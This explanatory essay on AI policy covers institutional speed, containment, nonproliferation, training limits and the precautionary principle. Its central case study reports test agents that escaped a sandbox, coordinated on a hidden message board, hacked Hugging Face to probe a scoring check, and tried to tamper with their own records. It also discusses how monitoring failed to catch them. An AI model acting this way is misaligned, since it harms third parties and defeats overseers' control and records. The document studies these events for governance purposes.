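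Voluntary measures can come sooner than binding rules. President Trump and six companies signed the Accord 11 weeks after OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, and developers have paused some of their training within weeks of an incident. But the Accord has no legal force, and a company that pauses voluntarily can decide when to resume.

In November 2026, Mother Jones reported that requirements for independent audits of AI companies were still slowly taking shape through state laws, agreements with the White House and disputes in Congress. Until those requirements apply, an organisation such as METR can inspect a company's internal work only if the company agrees. Anthropic has said it is giving six METR staff "employee-like" access, which is far more than most outsiders get. Mother Jones notes that the arrangement still falls well short of the independence that bank examiners have.

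### The argument from slow adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor think that rapid progress in AI models gives a misleading picture of how quickly society will change. Their argument runs as follows:

1. AI's benefits and risks come mainly from its use, not from its development.
2. Use spreads only as fast as people, organisations and institutions can change, which for earlier general-purpose technologies took decades.
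3. AI's effects will therefore be gradual, even if the models improve suddenly.

The history of electricity supports the second premise. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electric power had little visible effect on productivity. Factory owners gained much from it only after they redesigned their buildings around production lines, reorganised the work and changed how they hired and trained people.

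Safety concerns slow adoption further where mistakes have serious consequences. Narayanan and Kapoor examined about 50 uses of statistical prediction to make decisions about people, in areas such as criminal justice and insurance. Most relied on techniques that were decades old. A more complex system, a tool from the company Epic that predicts sepsis, had seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Its developers had trained it on data that included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which revealed the answer it was meant to predict.

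In high-risk areas, rules and institutions are often in place before a technology is adopted. A new medical device, for example, may need approval from the US Food and Drug Administration before a hospital can use it. Narayanan and Kapoor mention credible concerns that the rules for high-risk AI are too burdensome.

Wider use of AI also appears to be growing gradually. In August 2024, 40% of US adults used generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. In the US Census Bureau's survey of businesses, the share using AI rose from about 18% in November 2025 to 22% in July 2026. A quantity that doubles every four months would have quadrupled in that time. If the share kept rising by half a percentage point a month, half of US firms would use AI by early 2031.

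The share of firms using AI doesn't measure how heavily each one uses it, and heavy users' usage can change quickly. At OpenAI, researchers' median daily spending on coding agents rose from $1,500 to $2,400 between September and October 2026. Slow average adoption could also hide rapid adoption in a sector where failures are serious. Pendleton and colleagues argue that this is happening in critical infrastructure, where a failed control system could cut off electricity or water. They add that as AI replaces workers, fewer people will be able to step in when it fails.

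### Harm that does not wait for adoption

The argument from slow adoption is much weaker for deliberate attacks, because attackers do not have to wait for ordinary firms to adopt AI. A company may have to consult lawyers, retrain staff and connect a model to old software before using it, while a criminal can download one and start the same day. The criminal does not seek regulatory approval, and his victims suffer most of the harm if the model makes a mistake. Slow adoption can even help him if his targets are slow to use AI in their defence.

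Models can also cause harm before they are released. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, and Claude models gained access to real organisations' systems in much the same way. Narayanan and Kapoor's first premise is therefore too strong. Most of AI's effects may well come from widespread use, but a single developer or attacker can do serious damage without it.

Nobody has shown that harm is growing as fast as capabilities. The FBI's figure of $893 million in losses from AI-assisted crime covers only 2025, so it can't show a trend. The recent incidents are too few and too varied in cause to give a growth rate. Capabilities can grow for years without a matching rise in damage if attackers lack motives or materials, or if defences improve.

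The claim that AI is outpacing institutions therefore holds most clearly for capabilities on well-defined computer tasks, when the response is binding law. Even with the slower doubling time, those capabilities would grow about 35-fold if legislators took three years to complete a law. There is too little evidence to say how fast models are improving at work that requires judgement. Adoption across the economy is slow enough for institutions to keep up in many areas, though perhaps not in critical infrastructure.

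Whether AI is outpacing the rules meant to prevent harm depends on how the harm would come about. Governments have more time to deal with harm that would occur only after thousands of firms changed how they work. They may have very little time if an attacker needs only a newly released model, or if the danger arises inside a developer's own laboratory. If legislators start writing a law only after the first such incident, it will probably come too late for the next one.

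## Containing AI systems and limiting the spread of their capabilities

Delays in making rules for AI do less damage if someone can keep AI within limits in the meantime. Some containment proposals would limit a single AI system, others a capability that many systems might have, and others the development of more advanced AI.

| What people try to contain | Typical measure | What success would mean |
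| --- | --- | --- |
| One AI system | The developer tests it on computers cut off from the internet | It affects nothing outside the limits its developer set, and people can stop it at any time |
| A capability | Governments track advanced chips, and companies guard model weights | People who would misuse the capability can't get it while it could still do serious damage |
| AI development | Governments cap the computing power used in training | Nobody trains a model beyond the cap, and other countries can check this |

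A laboratory can contain an AI system but fail to limit the spread of its capabilities, or the reverse. It could seal off its test computers perfectly and then publish the model's weights. OpenAI had never released the model most responsible for the attack on Hugging Face, but the attack came from OpenAI's own computers.

### The Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for download. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. OpenAI expected the agents to work alone and without internet access, although they could fetch software from a shared internal service. To measure the models' full abilities, it left out safeguards that its public products have.

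The test had 898 tasks, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them. The test's designers had unintentionally made some tasks impossible. Agents stuck on such tasks exchanged messages through the shared service, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimate that about 1,200 agents used the unauthorised message board. These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so more than nine in ten stayed off the board. The investigators, two from METR and one from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 very long transcripts to examine and relied heavily on AI agents they call "often-unreliable", so their counts are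 approximate.

The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the test's scoring worked. Within hours they had a way to produce the answers to their tasks, but they believed the scoring program would reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the program did not check for cheating, so the days they spent intruding into Hugging Face's systems could not have raised their scores.

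OpenAI had several chances to stop this. According to OpenAI's August technical report, in late May one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to the hacking test, but they advised that it could continue. The agents' activity brought down the shared service on 4 July. OpenAI repaired it and resumed hacking tests on 7 July, but the leaders of the response hadn't understood the message board's significance.

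The attack on Hugging Face's systems ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face noticed it first, with the help of an AI system that sorts security alerts, and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July, a day after an alert about its own network. No system was monitoring the agents' written reasoning during these tests. OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have raised the alarm more than a day before the breach, but this may be too optimistic, because OpenAI had improved its monitoring methods with hindsight.

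The agents ran code on 41 parts of Hugging Face's production system, copied four private code repositories and obtained credentials and some internal data. They also gained full control of a group of OpenAI's research computers. SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, a Vietnamese news report, adds that the agents accessed five customer datasets. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets.

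Neither company has given a total cost. Hugging Face had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and bring in outside investigators. It asked OpenAI for $100 million of computing power and the agents' full records (Constantin, 2026, *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI*). The $100 million is a demand rather than a measure of the loss. OpenAI had agreed to neither request by 27 July. It shut down the family of models involved and reports significant costs and delays to its research. The outside investigation alone used about $400,000 of computing credits.

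A sealed computer would have been safer, but the agents needed software to do their tasks, and they escaped through the connection that supplied it. OpenAI later found that ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software can make a model over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during this test. Tests of a model's full abilities deliberately leave out such protections, so developers need their strongest isolation for those tests.

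### Whether the agents "went rogue"

Ken Archer, in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* (2026), an essay written with Nobel Suhendra, denies that the incident is evidence of rogue AI. Archer is a philosopher who works on responsible AI at Microsoft, and Suhendra studies computer science at Oxford. They think the whole idea of rogue AI contradicts itself:

1. A rogue AI would be a general intelligence that carries out an instruction so single-mindedly that it accepts any damage along the way.
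2. General intelligence includes the ability to step back and question a plan when events show that it makes no sense.
3. A truly general intelligence would therefore question an absurd instruction instead of carrying it out literally.

They argue that language models can't step back like this and can only continue the story in their input. On this view, the incident shows a limit of the models' intelligence.

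The agents' pursuit of a check that didn't exist fits this description well. So does the impression of Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own analysis and told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

But some agents did question the plan. One paused, writing that it should not do unauthorised harm to real systems, then carried on after another agent posted "GO". Others left the message board because they judged the attack unethical, and a few acted to stop the transfer of private data. If these agents were also just extending a story, as Archer and Suhendra could reply, then nothing an agent wrote or did could count as questioning a plan, and the incident would no longer be evidence for their view.

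The second premise also defines general intelligence as including good judgement. People sometimes pursue absurd plans to the end, and nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence. A system without such judgement could still excel at hacking, and Archer and Suhendra accept that AI poses risks.

Observers disagree about how much the incident implies about the future. An investigator writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence called it a major warning shot, and possibly the last one. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI close to zero, according to Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026). California has sued OpenAI, alleging that it ignored warning signs and created foreseeable dangers by testing risky models in an insecure environment.

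Hundreds of agents went "rogue" in the sense of acting outside human direction, but there is little evidence that they had a hostile aim. They were trying to pass a test, and Greenblatt (2026), in a summary of the investigation, reports that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, even though they tried to tamper with their own records. OpenAI began stopping the tests soon after its alert on 19 July, but the attack had begun eight days earlier.

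### The case for nonproliferation

Isolating one system does nothing about other people who have a similar system. Nonproliferation tries to stop a dangerous capability from spreading to them. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that terrorists could use AI to engineer biological weapons or attack power grids. Even rival states share an interest in preventing this, much as they do with nuclear material. The paper proposes controls at three points:

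- **Chips.** Governments would monitor shipments of advanced AI chips, keep track of inventories and use security features that report a chip's location.
- **Weights.** Developers would protect the weights of their most advanced models from outside hackers and from their own staff.
- **Safeguards.** Companies would detect and block malicious requests, as firms that make DNA to order can refuse to supply known pathogens.

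These controls complement one another, because an attacker could train a model, steal one or misuse one through a company's service. But they don't stop a developer from publishing a dangerous model. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, point out that one company can freely release a model that another would consider too dangerous. Licence terms offer little protection, since Chinese military users allegedly used Meta's open-weight models despite an explicit prohibition. Özcan and colleagues propose that developers open up their models in stages, as they show that each model is safe enough. But unless a rule binds every developer, the least cautious can still release a dangerous model.

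### Why a fixed capability is hard to contain

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, accepts in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that AI could help terrorists carry out catastrophic attacks, but she argues that indefinite nonproliferation would fail and damage freedom.

She distinguishes two kinds of policy target. A frontier target concerns the most advanced models at any given time, such as the next model that needs a record amount of computing. A fixed-capability target concerns a particular ability, such as helping a novice engineer smallpox. Building the best model keeps getting more expensive, while matching any past level of performance gets cheaper. Preventing terrorist misuse is a fixed-capability target, so it gets harder every year.

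Spending on AI training can rise quickly while the cost of matching an existing model falls. Hendrycks and colleagues report that investment in AI training has doubled every year for nearly a decade, a 16-fold increase in four years. One company claimed to match GPT-3 two years later at a tenth of the cost. At that rate, a capability that first cost $100 million would cost $1 million after four years and $100,000 after six. The rate comes from a single claim about an old model, so it could be quite different for a skill such as designing pathogens.

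An attacker who downloads a model pays only for computers to run it, not for its training. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company analysed the attack with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. One reader claimed that four small "Spark" computers could run it well enough for such work, while another wondered whether it would take a server with eight high-end chips. Even eight chips is far fewer than the hundreds of thousands that Toner says a frontier training cluster may contain.

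Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a nuclear weapon kept falling. At first, governments could watch a few mines and enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become more intrusive and less effective.

She still supports delaying the spread of dangerous capabilities for months or years, because this lengthens what she calls the adaptation buffer, the time defenders have to prepare. Her argument covers only misuse, and doesn't apply to frontier targets or to the danger of losing control of an AI system.

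### "Extraordinary" intervention

In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan made a related case in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They consider a government intervention more "extraordinary" the more of these marks it has:

- It restricts an activity because of harm that people expect, not harm that has occurred, especially when less restrictive alternatives exist.
- It restricts the liberty of people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose product a criminal might misuse.
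- It bypasses the normal process of government, for example through an emergency declaration or an executive order.

The more marks a measure has, the stronger its justification should be. A presidential order banning an open-weight model because terrorists might use it would have all three. The same ban passed as a law would at least have gone through a legislature. Stricter rules for hacking tests would be much less extraordinary, because these tests have already caused harm and the rules would bind the companies that run them. By these criteria, limits on what companies may publish therefore need a stronger justification than limits on how they test.

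Kapoor and Narayanan also use uranium to show what nonproliferation requires. Controlling nuclear weapons took a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. These controls were somewhat enforceable because the weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no equivalent physical bottleneck, they argue, since the core methods are well known and adversaries can match the best models within months. To keep a capability from spreading, a government would need ever stronger powers over what people may build, publish and research. Even then, a single breakthrough that made training cheaper could defeat the effort.

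Kapoor and Narayanan recall that the US government once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later governments rolled back the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping. This is a useful warning about restricting technology, but encryption mainly protects the people who use it, whereas a model that could design pathogens might help attackers more than defenders. As a contrasting example, Kapoor and Narayanan note that Americans accepted a lasting expansion of government surveillance after terrorists began using dynamite.

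Hugging Face's experience supports part of the case for open-weight models. When the company submitted records of the attack to leading commercial models, safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers and analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than days. Hugging Face says this is not an argument against safeguards, and providers could reduce the problem by giving verified defenders special access. Still, a ban on capable open-weight models would have prevented the company from using GLM-5.2.

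Their claim about bottlenecks holds for running and copying models, but much less for training the best ones, which takes huge numbers of advanced chips. Hendrycks and colleagues compare these chips to uranium. Toner agrees that export controls could realistically limit how many organisations can build the largest computing clusters, though they can't stop someone from running eight chips in a basement. A government that knows who has those clusters can identify the few developers likely to reach a dangerous capability first. It loses that advantage if someone steals a model's weights or the developer publishes them.

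A temporary delay can also be valuable. Suppose a new hacking capability would spread in eight months, but hospitals need 12 months to fix the weaknesses it would exploit. Delaying the spread by four months would remove the period in which hospitals are exposed. If the hospitals needed five years, the same delay would only shorten that period from 52 months to 48.

Kapoor and Narayanan accept that extra time can help defenders, but they expect nonproliferation to give them at most a few months. They also want its supporters to say at what point they would stop. A restriction that ends on a fixed date, or as soon as a named defence is ready, would meet that demand better than an open-ended one.

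### Limits on training

Isolation and nonproliferation both deal with models that already exist or that people are about to build anyway. A limit on training would act earlier, and the case for it starts from how little developers can predict:

1. Nobody can reliably tell before training which dangerous abilities a new frontier model will have.
2. Once the model exists, it may do damage inside the laboratory, and someone may steal or publish its weights.
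3. If nobody trains the model, none of this can happen.
4. Frontier training takes so much computing power that a limit would bind only a few organisations.
5. Governments should therefore forbid training beyond a set level until developers can show that they can contain the result.

The Hugging Face incident supports the second step, because the model that drove the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that Europe's rules may not cover such a model. A rule that applies only at release would come too late for models like this one.

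The conclusion also depends on whether the damage avoided by pausing training would outweigh the benefits lost. Those benefits include better tools for defenders, and people disagree strongly about both the damage and the benefits. OpenAI delayed its largest planned training run after the incident, but a voluntary pause doesn't bind its competitors.

A binding limit must also be set on something inspectors can measure. Computing power, the obvious choice, is a poor guide to danger. OpenAI describes the research model behind most of the attack as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, yet Greenblatt attributes only about 5% of the activity to Sol. That share may partly reflect how many agents ran on each model, but a cap based on scale would have treated the two models much the same.

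A fixed cap also becomes weaker as training methods improve. If the computing needed for a given ability fell tenfold every two years, after four years the cap would allow abilities that now require 100 times as much computing as it permits. Governments would have to keep lowering the cap to hold abilities constant, and each reduction would restrict more organisations. A limit on training therefore starts as a frontier target but gradually becomes a fixed-capability target, with the problems Toner describes.

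Checking compliance abroad is harder still. Even if inspectors can count the chips in a data centre, they also need to know whether those chips are training a new model or serving the users of an old one. Toner thinks that security features in chips might eventually help to verify an agreement between the United States and China, but they need much more technical work. Governments may not even know what happens in their own countries' laboratories. California alleges in its lawsuit that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had made only 27 of these incidents public.

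Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that voluntary pauses can end the race between powerful states and propose deterrence instead. If one state tried to gain dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project with cyberattacks or, in extreme cases, strikes on its data centres. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

Michael Mazarr of the research organisation RAND thinks that such threats could cause the war they are meant to prevent. His paper *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. There is also no obvious point at which a rival's progress would justify an attack, so either side might misjudge the other's progress and attack. He proposes that both countries promise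 not to attack each other's AI projects, while they gather better intelligence and strengthen their societies against AI-related harm.

His plan would lower the danger of war, but it wouldn't limit training. He calls for continued American investment in AI so that the United States doesn't fall decisively behind. The plan also depends on superintelligence arriving gradually and unevenly, as he expects. He acknowledges that leaders who expected a sudden breakthrough might still be tempted to undermine a rival's progress.

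### Whether control can make a "feral" technology worse

In *Is AI becoming feral?* (2026), the Oxford scholars Ravetz, Zumbrunn and Ramirez make a broader objection to control. They use "feral" for something that people tamed but that then escaped their control and became worse than wild. Their model is the imported goats that went feral and destroyed the vegetation of islands. They claim that trying to control a feral technology can make it more dangerous.

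They suggest two ways this could happen with AI. More tests and controls may create false confidence while people overlook how AI agents, markets and institutions affect one another. A hurried fix may also push bad behaviour to where it is harder to see.

Ravetz and colleagues' historical examples show that technologies can have effects nobody planned, but they don't support the claim that trying to control a technology makes its effects worse very well. Printing spread religious revolt in ways its early users could neither predict nor contain, but the authorities later brought the English Bible under royal and church oversight, which helped restore order. The telegraph contributed to cycles of financial speculation and collapse, but Ravetz and colleagues don't say that attempts to control it made these cycles worse.

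The Hugging Face incident is better evidence. OpenAI's repairs in early July cleared the agents' message board, and the company restarted its hacking tests. A day later, agents had created a new board in a different form, and the attack followed within the week. OpenAI was too confident in a partial fix. But the repairs didn't cause the attack, and without them the agents would have kept their administrator access. Stopping the tests and locking away the models ended the activity.

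Some forms of control can backfire. Safeguards hindered Hugging Face's investigators, and Mazarr gives good reasons to fear a policy of threatened sabotage. But these are objections to particular measures rather than to control in general. Ravetz and colleagues don't reject control altogether, and they recommend measures that people can monitor, challenge and reverse.

That advice favours delaying a risky open-weight release. A government can end a delay next month, but it can't undo a release.

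## The precautionary principle applied to AI

If a government can end a delay in releasing an AI system but can't undo the release, it has a reason to wait even before anyone knows whether the system would do harm. The precautionary principle turns this reasoning into a rule for acting before there is proof of harm. It has a precursor in German environmental policy of the 1970s, and *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) notes that variations of it appear in at least 14 international documents. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives asbestos as an example of what supporters of the principle want to avoid. Regulators wanted proof that asbestos caused lung disease, and by the time they had it, it was often too late to prevent severe damage.

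### Damage, evidence and remedy

The philosopher Neil Manson argued in 2002 that every version of the principle specifies a kind of damage that an activity might do, how much evidence of that damage is enough to justify a remedy, and what the remedy is (summarised in Turner and Hartzell, *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, 2004). One version for AI would be that a developer must not publish a model's weights if laboratory tests suggest the model could help a novice make a biological weapon. Changing one part can produce a very different rule. If the mere possibility of such help were enough, the rule would cover almost every capable model, because nobody can show that such help is impossible.

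Turner and Hartzell point out that instead of banning an activity, people can make the harm less likely, limit its size, or arrange in advance to repair it. Precaution can therefore lead to adaptation as well as containment. For example, a government takes a precaution without restricting any AI system when it pays hospitals to prepare for AI-assisted cyberattacks before any have occurred.

The best-known weak version comes from the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", governments may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists, lawyers and environmentalists wrote in 1998, is stronger. It covers any threat of harm to health or the environment, and it puts the burden of proof on whoever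 wants to carry out the activity. Sunstein cites four versions that the legal scholar Richard Stewart distinguished, from weakest to strongest:

| Version | Rule | What it could require for a new AI model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nonpreclusion | Uncertainty about a serious risk is no bar to regulation | Legislators may demand safety tests before anyone has shown that the model is dangerous |
| Margin of safety | Activities must stay below the level at which anyone has found or predicted harm | The developer stops well short of the skill level that worries biologists |
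| Best available technology | Those responsible must use the best safeguards, unless they show that there is no appreciable risk | The developer uses the strongest isolation and monitoring that exist |
| Prohibition | The activity may not go ahead until its supporters show that there is no appreciable risk | The developer may not release the model without such evidence |

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a legal paper, applies the Rio version of the precautionary principle to AI. It argues that AI meets the threshold of serious or irreversible damage because so many leading experts now fear for humanity's future. It compares these experts with the small island states that called for precaution in the climate negotiations of the 1990s, when the science was less settled than it is today.

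Human extinction would be serious and irreversible. But experts' alarm is only as credible as their reasons for it, and their forecasting records don't show who is right about long-term risks. The Rio version also requires little of a government once AI meets the threshold. Turner and Hartzell note that someone who takes no precautions still complies, as long as they don't give scientific uncertainty as their reason. A government could cite cost as its reason for not regulating AI and still comply.

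Sunstein considers the weak version a truism, though a useful one because some people reject it. In a 1998 survey, nearly a fifth of Americans agreed that nobody should take costly steps against global warming until people were sure it was a problem. The philosopher Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, thinks the weak version does more, because it rules out any decision method that scientific uncertainty can paralyse. There are no agreed odds for an AI-assisted biological attack, so a government that insisted on a full cost-benefit analysis might never act.

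### What the developer would have to prove

If the burden of proof shifted to developers, they would have to show that a system is safe to a set standard, not with absolute certainty. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy says this requirement is commonly misread as demanding the impossible. No general method can certify every AI system as safe, but a regulator might, for example, demand good evidence that a model fails in fewer than one in 1,000 uses. About 3,000 realistic tests without a failure could provide that evidence.

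The burden of proof also affects what people find out. A company that must show its product is safe has a reason to investigate it, while a company whose product is presumed safe may prefer not to. This is a good argument for putting at least part of the burden on AI developers, because they control most of the evidence.

A strict standard could also keep useful models off the market, and small developers may be unable to afford the tests. The encyclopedia describes a compromise in which those who want a restriction first provide some evidence of a serious threat, and the developer then has to supply information about its product to get approval.

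### Sunstein's objection

Sunstein's main target is a strong version that requires regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and regulation is expensive. He assumes that the risk must have at least minimal scientific plausibility. His argument is:

1. Strong precaution forbids any step that carries a plausible risk to health, safety or the environment.
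2. Every option carries such a risk, including strict regulation and doing nothing.
3. Strong precaution therefore forbids every option.

A ban on capable open-weight models might stop a terrorist from obtaining one, but it would also have deprived Hugging Face of the model it used to analyse the July attack. Halting all AI research might prevent a disaster, but it might also delay a life-saving treatment.

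Sunstein thinks people overlook this conflict because they look at only some of the risks. They mind losses more than missed gains of the same size, and they worry most about dangers that come easily to mind. News coverage can make an AI agent's break-in at a company easy to recall, but a medicine that researchers never discovered gets no coverage. He still accepts spending money on unlikely disasters, and writes that a one-in-100,000 chance of 100,000 deaths deserves extremely serious attention, although it amounts to one death on average.

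The objection works against the version of the principle he describes, but few people need to defend that version. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the objection assumes that any risk is enough to require precaution, and that the risks of acting and not acting are about equal. A rule that covered only catastrophic risks would not forbid a measure whose worst effect was to delay a better chatbot by a year.

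Raising the threshold for damage doesn't fully solve the problem, because a precaution might itself cause a catastrophe. Manson made this objection to what he called the "catastrophe principle", under which the mere possibility of a catastrophe requires a remedy. He compared it to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because unbelief might bring eternal punishment. For all anyone knows, there might instead be a god who punishes people for believing out of self-interest. Similarly, halting AI because it might conceivably cause a plague might conceivably leave people without the system that would have stopped one. A usable principle needs more specific requirements for the evidence and the remedy.

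### Maximin and Gardiner's four conditions

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, in *A core precautionary principle* (2006), proposes a version based on maximin, a rule for choosing without probabilities. Someone who follows maximin compares the worst outcome of each option and takes the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which higher numbers are better:

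| | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Option A | 7 | 6 |
| Option B | 15 | 5 |

The worst outcome is 6 for option A and 5 for option B, so maximin favours A. Choosing A gives up a possible 15 to avoid a worst case that is only one point lower. If scenario 1 had a probability of 99%, option A would average 6.99 and option B 14.9, so choosing A would be absurd.

Gardiner therefore recommends maximin only under four conditions:

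1. Nobody can know the probabilities, or the estimates are extremely insecure.
2. The decision-makers care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable possible outcomes.
4. The threats are realistic.

There are no known probabilities for AI's worst possible harms, such as an engineered pandemic or a permanent loss of control, though there are for lesser ones such as phishing. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023), however, defends precaution as a form of risk-avoidance, in which people give more weight to worse outcomes even when they know the exact odds. If this is right, better forecasts alone would not remove the case for precaution.

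It is much harder to argue that people care little about what they would give up. Someone with an incurable disease may care a great deal about faster medical research. How much people care depends on the remedy, because a six-month delay in publishing one model's weights would sacrifice far less than an indefinite halt to AI development.

The possible outcomes without precaution are clearly unacceptable if they include millions of deaths. But maximin favors caution only if the cautious option has a better worst outcome, and a pause by one company may not have one. If its competitors carry on, one of them could still build the system that causes the catastrophe, so the worst outcome would be the same with or without the pause. A binding agreement among all the developers able to build such a system would have a better worst outcome, as long as enforcing it didn't risk a war.

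AI agents' break-ins and developers' own doubts about biological weapons are credible reasons to expect serious misuse or accidents. Whether they also make human extinction realistic is much more controversial.

AI therefore comes closest to meeting Gardiner's conditions when the remedy is narrow, applies to everyone who could cause the harm, and addresses a specific catastrophic capability. A general halt to AI does not meet the condition about gains for anyone who expects large benefits from the technology.

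Steel objects that the conditions make the decision too easy. Almost any sensible rule would favour a measure that sacrifices little and is sure to prevent a possible catastrophe, so Gardiner's version gives little guidance when precautions require large sacrifices or might fail. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) argues that Gardiner has not found the core of people's ideas about precaution, and that a handful of practices from navigation match those ideas better.

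### Steel's test of consistency

Steel's own version handles harder cases by adjusting the damage, the evidence and the remedy to one another, so that a more plausible and severe threat justifies a more aggressive remedy. He makes this proportionality more precise with two requirements. Consistency means that the version of the principle used to justify a precaution must not also be grounds for rejecting it. Efficiency means choosing the least costly of the precautions that pass this test.

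A rule against doing anything that could conceivably cause mass death would forbid training a powerful new AI model. But it would also forbid stopping the training, because the model might conceivably prevent a pandemic. The rule therefore fails the consistency test. Steel's solution is to set the goal first, here preventing mass death, and then require only as much evidence as is needed to make the rule consistent.

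The government might instead require credible experimental evidence. If trials showed that a model greatly improved novices' ability to make a pathogen, the rule would support keeping the model's weights private. It would weigh against secrecy only if there were comparable evidence that secrecy would cause mass death. With such evidence on both sides, this rule could not settle the matter either.

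The test also excludes some drastic measures. Steel gives the example of preventive war, such as the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. If no version of the principle can consistently recommend a war, the principle can't justify it. The same reasoning counts against bombing a rival state's data centres to stop it building superintelligence. The attack could start a nuclear war, so a rule against risking mass death would forbid the attack as well as the rival's project.

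Efficiency matters once several measures pass. If cutting test computers off from the internet protects people as well as ending the tests, the developer should cut the connection. Steel has shown that precaution can be coherent, but people applying it still have to judge whether two measures protect equally well, and proportionality includes no rule for comparing a small chance of catastrophe with a large and certain loss.

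### The argument from ruin

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, defend a much stricter rule for a small class of harms they call "ruin". Ruin is irreversible damage that spreads through a whole system, with human extinction as the extreme case. They accept ordinary cost-benefit analysis for local harms, but hold that nobody should take an action that could lead to ruin unless they are nearly certain it is safe.

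Taleb and colleagues mainly argue that small risks add up. If each exposure carries a probability *p* of ruin, and the exposures are independent, the chance of surviving *n* of them is (1 − *p*)^*n*, the same formula that gives a model's chance of passing *n* tests. With a 1% risk each time, the chance of survival is about 90% after 10 exposures, 37% after 100, and 0.004% after 1,000. A risk of one in 10,000, which they use as an example of a small one, also leaves a 37% chance of survival after 10,000 exposures. Anyone who accepts one exposure because the risk is small has the same reason to accept the next, so a long enough series of decisions that each look reasonable makes ruin nearly certain.

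For AI, an exposure might be the training of a new frontier model or the publication of its weights. The argument then needs several premises:

- At least one possible result is ruin, not just a very costly accident.
- The risk doesn't shrink fast enough as developers gain experience.
- Each exposure is a separate gamble.
- Avoiding the exposure lowers the total risk of ruin.

The survival figures depend on whether developers learn from each model. If the risk starts at 1% and halves with each new model, the chance of surviving stays at about 98% however many models follow. If the risk doubles each time because capabilities grow faster than safeguards, the chance falls to 72% after only five models. No one has measured a rate for either trend.

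The gambles may not be separate. A person who puts the risk at 1% might mean that there is a 1% chance that all models of a certain kind are catastrophic and a 99% chance that none are. Surviving the first such model would then show that the rest are safe, and the chance of surviving 100 of them would be 99%, compared with 37% if each were a separate gamble. For 100 similar AI models, the chance lies between these figures, because the models share some of their risk, but new ones differ from old ones and people keep finding new uses for them.

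Taleb and colleagues treat natural risks to the planet as practically zero, since life has survived them for over three billion years. That record doesn't cover nuclear war or engineered diseases. If advanced AI reduced the risk from such dangers by more than the risk it added, refusing to build it would increase the total chance of ruin. A supporter of AI would need evidence of this net reduction, just as a critic needs evidence that AI could cause ruin.

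They also argue that ruin does infinite harm because it is permanent, so even a tiny probability of it outweighs any finite benefit. This argument gives no way to choose between options if they all carry some chance of ruin, because the expected harm of each is then infinite. A society could choose the option with the lowest chance of ruin, but it would again need to compare probabilities, at least roughly.

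Taleb and colleagues try to do without such estimates by asking whether a harm can spread. They would allow nuclear power on a small scale, because the damage from an accident stays local, but would severely limit genetically modified crops, because these can breed with wild plants and nobody can then separate them. By this test, AI-written phishing calls for ordinary risk management. A published model resembles the crops in that it spreads and nobody can recall it. But a translation program that nobody can recall is still no threat to humanity, so the argument applies only to models that could do ruinous damage.

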